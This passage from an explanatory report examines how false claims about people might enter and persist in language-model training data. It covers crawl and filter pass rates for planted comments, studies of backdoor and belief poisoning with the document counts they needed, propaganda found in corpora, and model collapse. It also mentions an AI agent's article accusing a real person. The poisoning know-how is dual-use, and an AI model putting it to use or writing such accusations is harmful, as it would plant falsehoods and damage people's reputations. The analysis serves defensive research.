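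| Step | Share that gets through | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The rule-based filters remove pages that are too short or too long, contain repetitive text or too many symbols, or come from blocked addresses. The English filter mostly removes pages in other languages, so a developer building a multilingual model would keep many of those pages. The quality filter scores how a page is written. One test page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored almost 300 times the pass mark.

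The wording of a comment made little difference to whether its page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for pages with altered comments. The researchers also had a model revise comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. Some of these comments made false and damaging claims about public figures. The revisions did not significantly raise the pass rate, probably because a comment is only a small part of the page.

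Other researchers have found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that feasible for automated commenting.

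The lower end of that range looks optimistic because the 3.4 percent includes every page with a detected comment system, whether or not a stranger can use it. In the researchers' breakdown of comment systems, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages (23 percent) had a form that accepts comments without an account. If only those pages count, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03 percent and the number of pages rises to about 820,000. Spam protection that is invisible in a stored page would lower the chance further.

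The filters for Dolma 3 are also only one example. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that rules and a language filter reduced 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.8 billion, or 15 percent. The matching steps in the simulation kept a similar share, 12 percent. Removing duplicates then cut the remaining real corpus by three-quarters, to 9.7 billion documents, but had no effect in the simulation. This is probably because Olmo 3 combined 104 crawls, which contain the same pages many times, while the simulation used one.

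When the Olmo 3 software found near-identical pages, it kept the most recently crawled one. This helps someone who gets a false sentence corrected, because the corrected page can replace the older version. But the software searched for near-copies within each of 32 separate batches, so both versions could survive in different batches. Under the same rule, the software would keep a page with a new false comment over an earlier copy without it.

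### Advertisements

Automated advertisements also put strangers' text on other people's pages, but scripts load them too late for Common Crawl's copies to include them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in those copies and found no text advertisements. Ninety-three percent of the slots contained only an empty placeholder.

Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most advertisements then appeared inside a frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. About 6 percent of the slots produced readable text, but none of it was written by advertisers; it was all either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code.

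### What rewriting keeps and removes

Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had already passed the filters, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. Unnatural text almost disappeared, with random characters surviving in 1.2 percent of pages and word-for-word repetitions of an instruction in 1.0 percent. Trigger strings for unsafe answers survived in 6.7 percent, and claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent.

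The planted claims were written as a question and answer, a format that is unusual for a reader's comment and might help someone spot them. Both the claim and the format survived in 34.3 percent of the pages, while only the claim survived in another 31 percent.

That matters for claim laundering because style is often the only clue to a text's origin once its web address and author are gone. Someone reading Rathbun's article could notice the first-person grievance, the hostile tone and the usual marks of AI text. An encyclopedia-style paraphrase could make the same accusation without any of these. AI-text detectors would not help either, because a model wrote all the rewritten pages, including the accurate ones.

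Training data now commonly includes web pages rewritten by language models. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call model-written data a standard component of training. They compared instructions for turning web pages into tables, tutorials, maths problems and lists of frequently asked questions. One instruction is to write a list of questions that works as a standalone document, which could lead the model to drop references to the original page. A model with about a billion parameters rewrote pages well enough, judged by the test scores of models trained on its output, but a model that small contains few facts it could use to check a page.

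The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA applied five rewriting instructions to pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots and gained 2.1 trillion tokens. One false page can therefore become several differently worded documents, and the *Hubble* experiments showed that models can learn a biography from paraphrases. NVIDIA also publishes such data for other developers. One of them reports in *Motif 3* (2026) that NVIDIA's collection makes up about 70 percent of its own training corpus.

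Rewriting can also make a claim worse. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) audited 501 rewritten French medical pages and found that cautious statements sometimes became confident ones. When a page had little usable text, the rewriting model sometimes invented a clinical story. A newspaper's line that the bookbinder Brankovar "has faced allegations" could similarly become the false, unqualified statement that she sold a customer's atlas.

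*RePro* (2025) gives an example in which another method added a mention of the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to a page of facts about the Gallipoli campaign. The paper's own method stays closer to the source, but it deletes metadata as clutter, including the page's web address in the Gallipoli example.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a model rewrite training text as a defence. It instructs the model to remove malicious intent, including false information and propaganda, and tests this against several backdoor attacks. The method is more promising for text that looks hostile than for a calmly worded false claim about, say, a bookbinder. The model could not check whether that claim was true, so it could remove it only by toning down every accusation, including true ones.

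### Effects on trained models

Text can enter a corpus without changing a model trained on it, so Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text. They mixed it directly into the web portion of Dolma 3 in fixed amounts. They took their design from *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which had used models of up to seven billion parameters. Their own models came in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

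The planted texts favoured one company in each of three pairs, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text preferred the promoted company 51 to 57 percent of the time.

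The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that preference, before and after fine-tuning. The percentages in the headings are shares of all training tokens.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | Shift left after fine-tuning, at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
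| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, even the lowest rate, one planted token in 100,000, moved the largest model by 11 points. This model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so about 520,000 of them were planted. At roughly 50 tokens per text, that is about 10,000 texts, or some 260 copies of each of the 40 originals. The smallest model trained on a twentieth as many tokens, which may be why the lowest rate affected it less. A single blog post would contribute far less text than was planted for either model.

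Fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The two or three points that remained in the largest model are hard to distinguish from chance because each pair had only 20 test questions. Planted text did worst when it was plain prose, without labels marking the question and the answer. In that form, 0.1 percent of planted text moved the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning and by −0.3 points after it. This result is more relevant here because an agent's article is also plain prose.

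This result is still only weak reassurance. A preference between two well-known companies is different from a claim about someone the model has otherwise never encountered, because no other text competes with that claim. The test also can't show whether fine-tuning erased the preference or only kept it out of chat-style answers. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

Researchers could also study persistence in a released model. *Apertus* (2025) describes a model whose developers deliberately added a few harmless poisoned examples and invented personal details to its pretraining data. They published the poisoned examples, so anyone can check whether those examples still affect the finished model.

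### Propaganda in real corpora

Two audits looked for text that governments and their allies had already spread online. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. It found about 40,000 English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That satisfies the second test, capture. The researchers could not test whether a model had learned the pages' content, because the only suitable large model they had was older than most of the pages.

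The researchers could test older articles, such as one from January 2023 in which the Russian broadcaster RT repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed it almost word for word when given the opening sentence. But the model reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

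The RT result is good evidence that slanted text from the web entered a major model's training data. It does not show that the text came through Common Crawl, since other sites may have reprinted the article. A model that can complete an article from its first sentence also may not repeat the article's claim when answering a question. The failure with the other campaign is harder to interpret, because a model can train on a text without memorising its wording.

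Web design also affected which text Common Crawl captured. DFRLab found that it had stored pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites, without their articles, because scripts load the articles. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts, and the model could reproduce one almost word for word. When given the name of a company from another announcement, it also supplied the correct phone number.

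In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined CulturaX, an open corpus that its makers had already cleaned. The project's page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, reports that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, or 3.1 million, closely matched the wording of state-coordinated media. That is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The figure shows that ordinary cleaning leaves a lot of coordinated text in place, though the matching documents are not necessarily false.

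### An agent's own website

Nobody has measured how likely an article on an agent's own site is to be included, so the following calculation is only an illustration. The first factor becomes 1 because the agent can always post on its own site.

The second now depends mainly on whether the crawler visits. Vaughan (2026), in *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs*, reports that Common Crawl captured pages from 37.1 million registered domains that month, while its map of links covered 134.2 million. About 28 percent of known domains therefore had at least one page in the crawl. For the third factor, suppose that the article is in English and passes the other two filters as often as the comment pages did, which gives 0.288 × 0.471, or 0.136. The product is then:

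1 × 0.28 × 0.136 = 0.038

That is just under 4 percent, about the same as for a comment that somebody has already managed to post.

Every factor except the first could be badly wrong. Common Crawl prioritizes pages close to the well-connected core of the web, so 28 percent is probably too high for a new blog that nobody links to. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) likewise describes a core of well-linked pages that persists from crawl to crawl, while other pages appear in only some crawls. News reports condemning Rathbun's article linked to it, which probably made a crawler more likely to collect it. A blog post about Brankovar would attract no such links.

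Even if the crawler visits the site, it may not collect the article. Common Crawl (2026) explains that it cannot easily tell what fraction of a site it holds, partly because its crawler returns less often to pages that rarely change. Each new crawl may collect an article that is still online, but a crawl is probably more likely to miss a site that an earlier one missed. Text extraction should work better on an article than on a comment, unless scripts load the text. It is unknown how often these filters pass blogs written by agents, and leading companies may use different crawlers and filters.

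Common Crawl's index is public, so anyone can resolve one of these unknowns by looking up whether a crawl captured Rathbun's article.

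## How many false documents change what a model says

A single false page in a corpus of billions will rarely change what a model says. Researchers' estimates of how many it takes range from 16 copies to 10,000 documents. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they planted and how they judged success.

### From shares to counts

Early experiments fixed the share of the training text that an attacker controlled. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* tested four attacks on models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned as a chatbot. One attack, belief manipulation, changes what a model says about a subject without any trigger. For 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, the researchers planted invented chats in which an assistant always favoured one product of a pair or always got the comparison wrong. They then asked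 the finished models new questions about the same pairs and checked which of two opposite answers each model gave a higher probability.

The poisoned models leaned consistently towards the planted answers, even after fine-tuning. The largest one wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California. But the planted chats made up 0.1 percent of the training text, or 100 million tokens. If spread evenly, that is a million tokens for each of the 100 pairs, far more than the web holds about a typical bookbinder. The researchers tested smaller shares only with a different attack, in which a trigger phrase makes the model write gibberish. That attack still worked at 0.001 percent, but this doesn't show whether so small a share could plant a false belief.

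Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the gibberish attack depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training text and repeated every run three times.

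The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 percent of the largest's. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The same held for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and for one that they planted during fine-tuning to make a model comply with harmful requests.

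### Why a trigger is not a belief

This is good evidence that a few hundred pages can change a large model's behavior. But a backdoor is much easier to learn than a false claim about a person, so a few hundred is a poor estimate of how many pages would make a model repeat such a claim.

A trigger is a string that hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so nothing else in the corpus affects what the model learns to write after it. The attack succeeds if the model produces any nonsense when the trigger appears, so the model does not have to store a particular fact. By contrast, a model would have to repeat the specific accusation against the bookbinder Brankovar in reply to an ordinary question, whose wording the person who wrote the false page could not predict.

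A rare name resembles a backdoor trigger in that both appear in little other training text. Only two other pages mention Brankovar, so 250 pages falsely accusing her would be almost all of a model's training text about her. A politician's name appears in millions of other contexts that would compete with the same 250 pages. The number of false pages needed to change what a model says about an obscure person could therefore be closer to the number needed for a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test names or claims of any kind.

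They also found that the German-switching backdoor slowly became less reliable when they kept training the model on clean text. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the earlier training, but they could not explain why.

### Documents that state a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closer to testing a false claim. They further trained a finished chatbot model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on documents written by another model. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The writing model turned each description into 40,000 news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without the web pages the trained model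 kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The claims varied in plausibility. Some were about events after the model's original training text ended, so it had learned nothing that contradicted them. Others were believable but false accounts of earlier events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. The claims also included subtle technical errors, and absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

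To find how many documents it takes, the researchers trained the model on sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. The model usually began to treat a claim as true between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Absurd claims took more. For more believable claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well, as long as the total amount of training stayed the same.

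The researchers use "belief" in a practical sense. A model can repeat a sentence it has only memorised, so they also tested whether the model used the claim, defended it and represented it internally the way it represents true statements. One false claim they tested was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

- To see whether the model used the claim, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. All of these depend on how hot the ovens run.
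- To see whether it defended the claim, they told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
- To look inside the model, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and sort statements into true and false.

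Most of the planted claims, apart from the absurd ones, did well on the first two sets of tests. The model's responses to challenges sometimes cited supporting details from the false documents. Asking a different model to reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

The probes gave a more mixed result. An ordinary probe usually classified planted claims as true. The researchers then trained a second probe on a smaller model specifically to detect planted falsehoods, and it caught most of them. But it missed every claim about events after the original training text ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The false story about Brankovar's atlas would resemble the claims the probe missed, since it is plausible and nothing the model has learned contradicts it.

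The false claim was much less persistent when the researchers put it in the model's instructions instead of its training. The model repeated the claim but often dropped it when they told it to scrutinise its answer. A chatbot may therefore drop a claim it has just retrieved more easily than one it learned in training, although a web page in a search result does not have the force of an instruction.

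The apparent source of the documents hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to credit well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model learned the claims about equally well. Whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another mattered more. If this carries over to pretraining, an agent's blog post may teach a model a false claim about as well as a newspaper article does. However, each version of the experiment used only one kind of document, so it didn't test what a model learns when a reputable source contradicts a doubtful one.

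These document counts are also hard to apply to pretraining. About half of the documents in the extra training concerned a single claim, and the model saw them after the rest of its training. A crawled page about Brankovar would be one among billions, and the model would train on other text for months after seeing it.

### What survives of a slanted story

Tian and Rizoiu also planted false statements without a trigger. In their first experiment, eight models trained on 1,000 statements giving the wrong capital for each of several countries. When the researchers compared the correct and wrong capitals directly, the models preferred the wrong one 95.8 to 100 percent of the time.

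The researchers then had each model play a guessing game with eight cities on a board. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of four contained the capital, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a choice. After training on false statements, the wrong capital was chosen only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true ones. This is partly because the rule can correct any single wrong answer, and partly because the models were less consistent when the question took an unfamiliar form. When a question put the true and false capitals in different groups, the smallest model favoured the false capital's group 42.4 percent of the time, although it had preferred the false capital in every direct comparison.

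Their second experiment used the false Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires. On 6 January 2020, police in New South Wales announced that they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people over bushfire offences. They had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

The researchers trained copies of a small model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. (The paper's main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the more detailed appendix calls it Qwen2.5-1.5B.) Each training set had 256,000 tokens and included 100 of these passages, and the false ones made up 1.76 percent of the text. All three training sets also included true passages that gave 183 as the number of people facing some kind of legal action, so a model could learn the number without seeing the false posts.

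Each version had three training runs, and each finished model answered twelve requests for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires. None of the requests contained the false claim, and ten of the twelve did not mention arson. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which training had produced them.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
| --- | --- |
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
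| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The model asserted the arrests most often when asked for a briefing. After training on the false posts, it did so in seven of nine briefings, compared with none after the other training. The three runs on false posts differed a lot, asserting the arrests in two, five and eight of their twelve answers, so the overall rate is uncertain. But neither of the other versions produced more than one such answer in any run.

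Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others had police arresting 13, 18 or 133 people for arson.

Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately, to find out which part of the posts led models to repeat the story. When the passages described arrests for arson, models made false arrest claims in 58 percent of answers if the number given was 24, and in 67 percent if it was 183. When the passages described charges over alleged deliberate fires, models made no false arrest claims with either number. Given the same request, one model wrote that police had charged 24 people, while another wrote, falsely, that police had arrested 24 people for arson.

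A fact-checker who looked only at the figure would have accepted both answers. The same problem would arise with Rathbun's article about Shambaugh. A later model could lose the accurate running times and still call Shambaugh prejudiced without evidence.

The result also makes distinctive details, such as Trieste and 4,300 euros, less useful for tracing a claim. A model might learn the false claim that Brankovar had cheated a customer from the post but lose the details. If it then output only the general claim, nobody could tell from the answer alone whether it came from the post or the model had generated it without a source.

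The models' numbers did not become more accurate either when they repeated the exact false figure less often. In a related test, the researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure was 24. As training went on, models trained on the false posts gave exactly 183 in 3 of 48 replies, down from 22, but the number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Some of this rise was unrelated to the posts, because models trained on neutral text also drifted towards numbers that were too high.

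The bushfire study tested one group of related claims on one small model, and the shares of false text it used were far higher than is likely in pretraining. In one extra run with only 25 false passages, six of the twelve answers said the arrests had happened, no fewer than with the larger number of passages. But a single run cannot establish how few passages would be enough.

### Learning a claim from its denial

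Corrections usually repeat the false claim, as Shambaugh's and Germain's did, so a model trained on them gets the claim and the denial together.

Slocum and colleagues tested a crude form of this by putting a warning at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both warnings weakened the model's acceptance of the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the model easily recognised it as false, but training on the document still led it to accept the claim.

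Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, describes the same problem with documents explicitly marked as fiction and calls it Negation Neglect. As a remedy, Penman proposes a separate module that edits the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a model's parameters, so that the model learns the text as fiction.

A likely reason for the effect is that a model in training learns to predict every token of a document, and a warning makes up only a few of those tokens. The rest of the document repeatedly states the claim.

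The label did work in one variant. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats that opened with an instruction to pretend throughout the conversation that a set of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claims, apparently because it had learned to make them only when told to pretend. Web pages don't come with such an instruction, so this offers little protection in pretraining.

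In the bushfire study, a model trained on the corrected posts mostly reproduced the corrected description of what police had done, and only three of its 36 answers asserted the arrests. But its answers gave a wrong count of people charged about as often (18 of 36) as those of a model trained on the false posts (17 of 36). After training on neutral text, two answers gave a wrong count.

For someone who wants to correct the record, this suggests writing mainly about what happened and repeating as little of the false claim as possible. The advice is tentative because neither experiment included text like a news report that debunks a claim. Such a report usually denies the claim throughout, unlike a false document with a label or a corrected post.

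Accurate information in the prompt can also help after training. When Tian and Rizoiu supplied the correct legal distinctions in the prompt, none of twelve answers from models trained on the false posts said the arrests had happened, although three still got the number of charges wrong. A chatbot that retrieves an accurate page might therefore answer correctly about a person even if its training data included a false claim. It could still repeat the claim if it answered without searching.

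### A dozen pages about one person

Suppose that the false story about Brankovar's atlas spreads to a dozen pages. The experiments give very different impressions of whether that is enough.

| Experiment | Planted text | Dose that worked | Share of training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | Biographies of invented people | 16 copies, if the prompt contained most of the biography | Under 0.00001% |
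| Souly and colleagues | A trigger followed by gibberish | 250 documents | 0.00016–0.0035% |
| *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* | Product preferences and wrong comparisons | About a million tokens per pair | 0.1% for all pairs together |
| Slocum and colleagues | Documents stating a false fact | 2,000–10,000 documents | About half |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Slanted posts about bushfires | 100 passages | 1.76% |

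Twelve pages are close to the sixteen copies at the top of the table and far below the thousands of documents that Slocum and colleagues needed. A dozen pages are as dangerous in a huge corpus as in a small one if a model responds to the number of false documents, but they have less effect as the corpus grows if it responds to their share of the text.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a case where the number of times a model was trained on invented claims did not determine whether it recalled them. They mixed invented biographies, each with five details such as a birth city and an employer, into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 30 percent or less of its training text, but about 80 percent of the details when they made up 40 percent. Longer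 training barely helped. With biographies at 20 percent, a smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

Their explanation is that a model has limited room, and training fills it with whatever most improves prediction overall, much as someone packs a knapsack with the most valuable items. A fact that rarely comes up is not worth the room until it becomes more frequent or the model becomes larger. They therefore expected each model size to have a minimum frequency below which it does not learn a fact. In experiments that varied how often each biography appeared, they measured this relationship:

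minimum frequency ∝ 1 / (number of parameters)^1.15

A model ten times as large can therefore learn a fact that is about 14 times as rare. This helps to explain why Souly and colleagues found a nearly constant number. The number of statements that a model needs is the minimum frequency multiplied by the length of the training text. If the text grows in proportion to the model, as it did in their main experiment, the two effects almost cancel:

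number needed ∝ (number of parameters)^1.15 in the denominator × (number of parameters) in the numerator = (number of parameters)^−0.15

Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the number needed would fall by a little over a third.

The two rules still give different predictions when the training text grows and the model does not. The formula then predicts that the number of false documents needed grows with the text. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found that a model of the same size memorized biographies less well after training on five times as much text. Souly and colleagues found no such weakening when the amount of text varied fourfold. The results may differ because biographies compete with all the other facts in the corpus for the model's capacity, while learning to produce gibberish after a trigger takes almost none. If so, the share of false documents is a better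 guide than their number for a claim about a person.

If all twelve Brankovar pages entered a corpus the size of Beam's, 23.8 trillion tokens, the false story would appear roughly once every 2 trillion tokens. Each page would probably have less than a one in 25 chance of entering. In the smaller *Hubble* corpus, a biography with sixteen copies appeared once every 6 billion tokens, about 320 times as often. If the relationship that Gu and colleagues measured held that far, a model would need about 1.2 trillion parameters, roughly 150 times as many as the *Hubble* model with 8 billion, to learn the story as well as that model learned the biography.

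This estimate extrapolates from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The *Hubble* model also needed a prompt containing most of the biography, so even a model of that size might not produce the story when a customer gives only Brankovar's name. A dozen pages are probably too few for most models, but the experiments do not rule out that the largest models could learn the story from them.

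Rewriting training text could reduce the number of false documents needed to change what a model says. Gu and colleagues added very short summaries, with only a name, birth date and occupation, to a collection of real Wikipedia biographies. When the summaries came to 30 percent of the length of the original text, the model learned roughly twenty times as many facts. A developer who has a model turn web pages into lists of facts might unintentionally make a false claim easier to learn in the same way.

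These experiments included real people, but mostly used true information about them. The Wikipedia biographies covered 275,000 people, and Wei and colleagues also inserted cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which contain personal details. Their 8-billion-parameter model learned those details from sixteen copies too. The false claim about the famous golfer Dustin Johnson was harmless. Tian and Rizoiu state that none of the false claims they wrote refers to a real person.

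None of these experiments planted a damaging false claim about a real person with only a few pages, and there are good ethical reasons not to. Researchers could instead invent people, give each one a dozen ordinary pages, and add between one and several hundred pages containing a false accusation. They could train models of different sizes on corpora of different lengths, then ask each model about each person by name, with search off, to measure how many false pages it takes for a model to repeat the accusation.

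## What happens to errors when models write from other models' text

A developer can train a new model on text that another model wrote, or a finished model can retrieve that text and write something new from it. A model trained on such text mainly loses rare details, both true and false. But when models retrieve articles and write from them, a particular false claim can stay in circulation.

### Training on model output

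*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the first loop widely known. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They then had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

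This process is called model collapse. Models first lose rare content, and later their output varies little and no longer resembles the original text. This happens mainly because any finite sample leaves out some of the rarest content, and the next model cannot learn what is missing. Limits in the models and the training method also add errors.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 documents contains a certain true detail, and that a model copies such proportions perfectly. It writes 1,000 new documents. Each has a 99.9 percent chance of lacking the detail, so the chance that they all lack it is:

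(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on those documents, the detail has a 37 percent chance of being permanently lost. If it survives, it can still disappear in a later generation, so the total chance of loss rises to about 53 percent after two generations and 73 percent after five. A detail in 1 of 100 documents has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of disappearing in the first generation.

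### Keeping the original text

This calculation assumes that each generation's text replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, answered an earlier version of Shumailov's work and similar studies by pointing out that new text usually accumulates alongside the old. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, errors on unseen stories increased. When they added the new stories to the old, errors stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so even the starting text came from models.)

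They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the newest data is a shrinking part of the whole, and the error added by generation n counts for only 1/n²:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

However many generations follow, the total therefore stays below about 1.64 times the error of the first.

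Even with a limit on average error, models can lose details. When Gerstgrasser and his co-authors repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Similarly, a corpus that keeps all its old pages still contains the two true pages about the bookbinder Brankovar, but their share shrinks as new text arrives.

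### The dispute since 2025

Much of the later disagreement was about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications. In one case, two groups looked at the same graph, in which a model's error doubled and then levelled off. One called this collapse, and the other took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

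Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. They still expected models to lose some rare real content, but could not say how much or how quickly.

Later theoretical results partly depend on the same choice of definition. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but only under certain standard assumptions. Without them, collapse can be arbitrarily fast. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review, cites a proof that a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1 percent of its training data is model-written. This is compatible with the more optimistic results, since a model can stop improving without getting worse. The extremes are less disputed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026)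 states that collapse is inevitable when models train only on model output, and that a sufficient share of real data is critical for stability.

The most relevant recent experiment tested facts about individuals. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and fine-tuned OPT-125m on sentences saying where they lived. The 200 most-mentioned people appeared hundreds of times, and the 1,000 least-mentioned about once each. Every later generation trained on a mixture of fresh true sentences and the previous model's output, with no false statements added deliberately. When 30 percent of the text was fresh, later generations named the right city for 19 percent of people, compared with 55 percent for models trained entirely on fresh text.

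Each generation in this test discarded the earlier text, so the test lacked the protection that Gerstgrasser's group studied. In Le's experiments with a much simpler model that counts word sequences, keeping all the old text prevented any loss of rare words.

Le also had some of the invented people move house between generations. When 40 percent moved each time and 30 percent of the text was fresh, models gave a former address for 8 percent of people. That share rose to 21 percent when each generation continued training from the previous model instead of starting again from the original OPT-125m. With entirely fresh text, the share was at most 3 percent.

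This is the closest case in model collapse research to a false claim that someone has since corrected. Model-written text can keep repeating the old version after people stop writing it. But the old addresses had once been true and all the human text had agreed on them, whereas a false claim in one blog post starts out much rarer.

Some filters worsen the loss of rare content. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5 percent of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57 percent when he kept a random half. A developer who selects typical-looking text could therefore discard true details about obscure people faster than one who selects at random.

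### What this means for little-known people

Under model collapse, true details about people like Brankovar would tend to disappear, because a finite sample misses rare content such as her opening hours and the line in the parish newsletter. A later model would then have less information to contradict a false story about her, and would be more likely to invent something.

Sampling is as likely to lose the blog post as the newsletter, and on average a statement's share of the text stays the same from one generation to the next, so sampling gives no reason to expect the false story about the atlas to spread. In the simplest case Shumailov and colleagues analysed, where sampling is the only source of error, the chance that one statement eventually displaces all the others equals its original share, so a false statement in 1 of 1,000 documents would have a 1 in 1,000 chance.

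Invented claims might become more common, but different models would often invent different ones. The repeated references to Williamson's non-existent paper suggest that models sometimes invent the same one. A particular false claim will spread reliably only if something favours it, such as a search engine that ranks it highly or writers who keep repeating it.

### Model-written answers in search results

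The second loop can happen without training. Grokipedia is a real example, because a model writes its articles partly from web pages, and other chatbots then cite those articles. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated such a loop with 200 questions from each of four public question sets. In each of ten rounds, five language models answered the questions, and the researchers added the answers to the documents that the models searched. They also deleted phrases that would have revealed a model had written the text.

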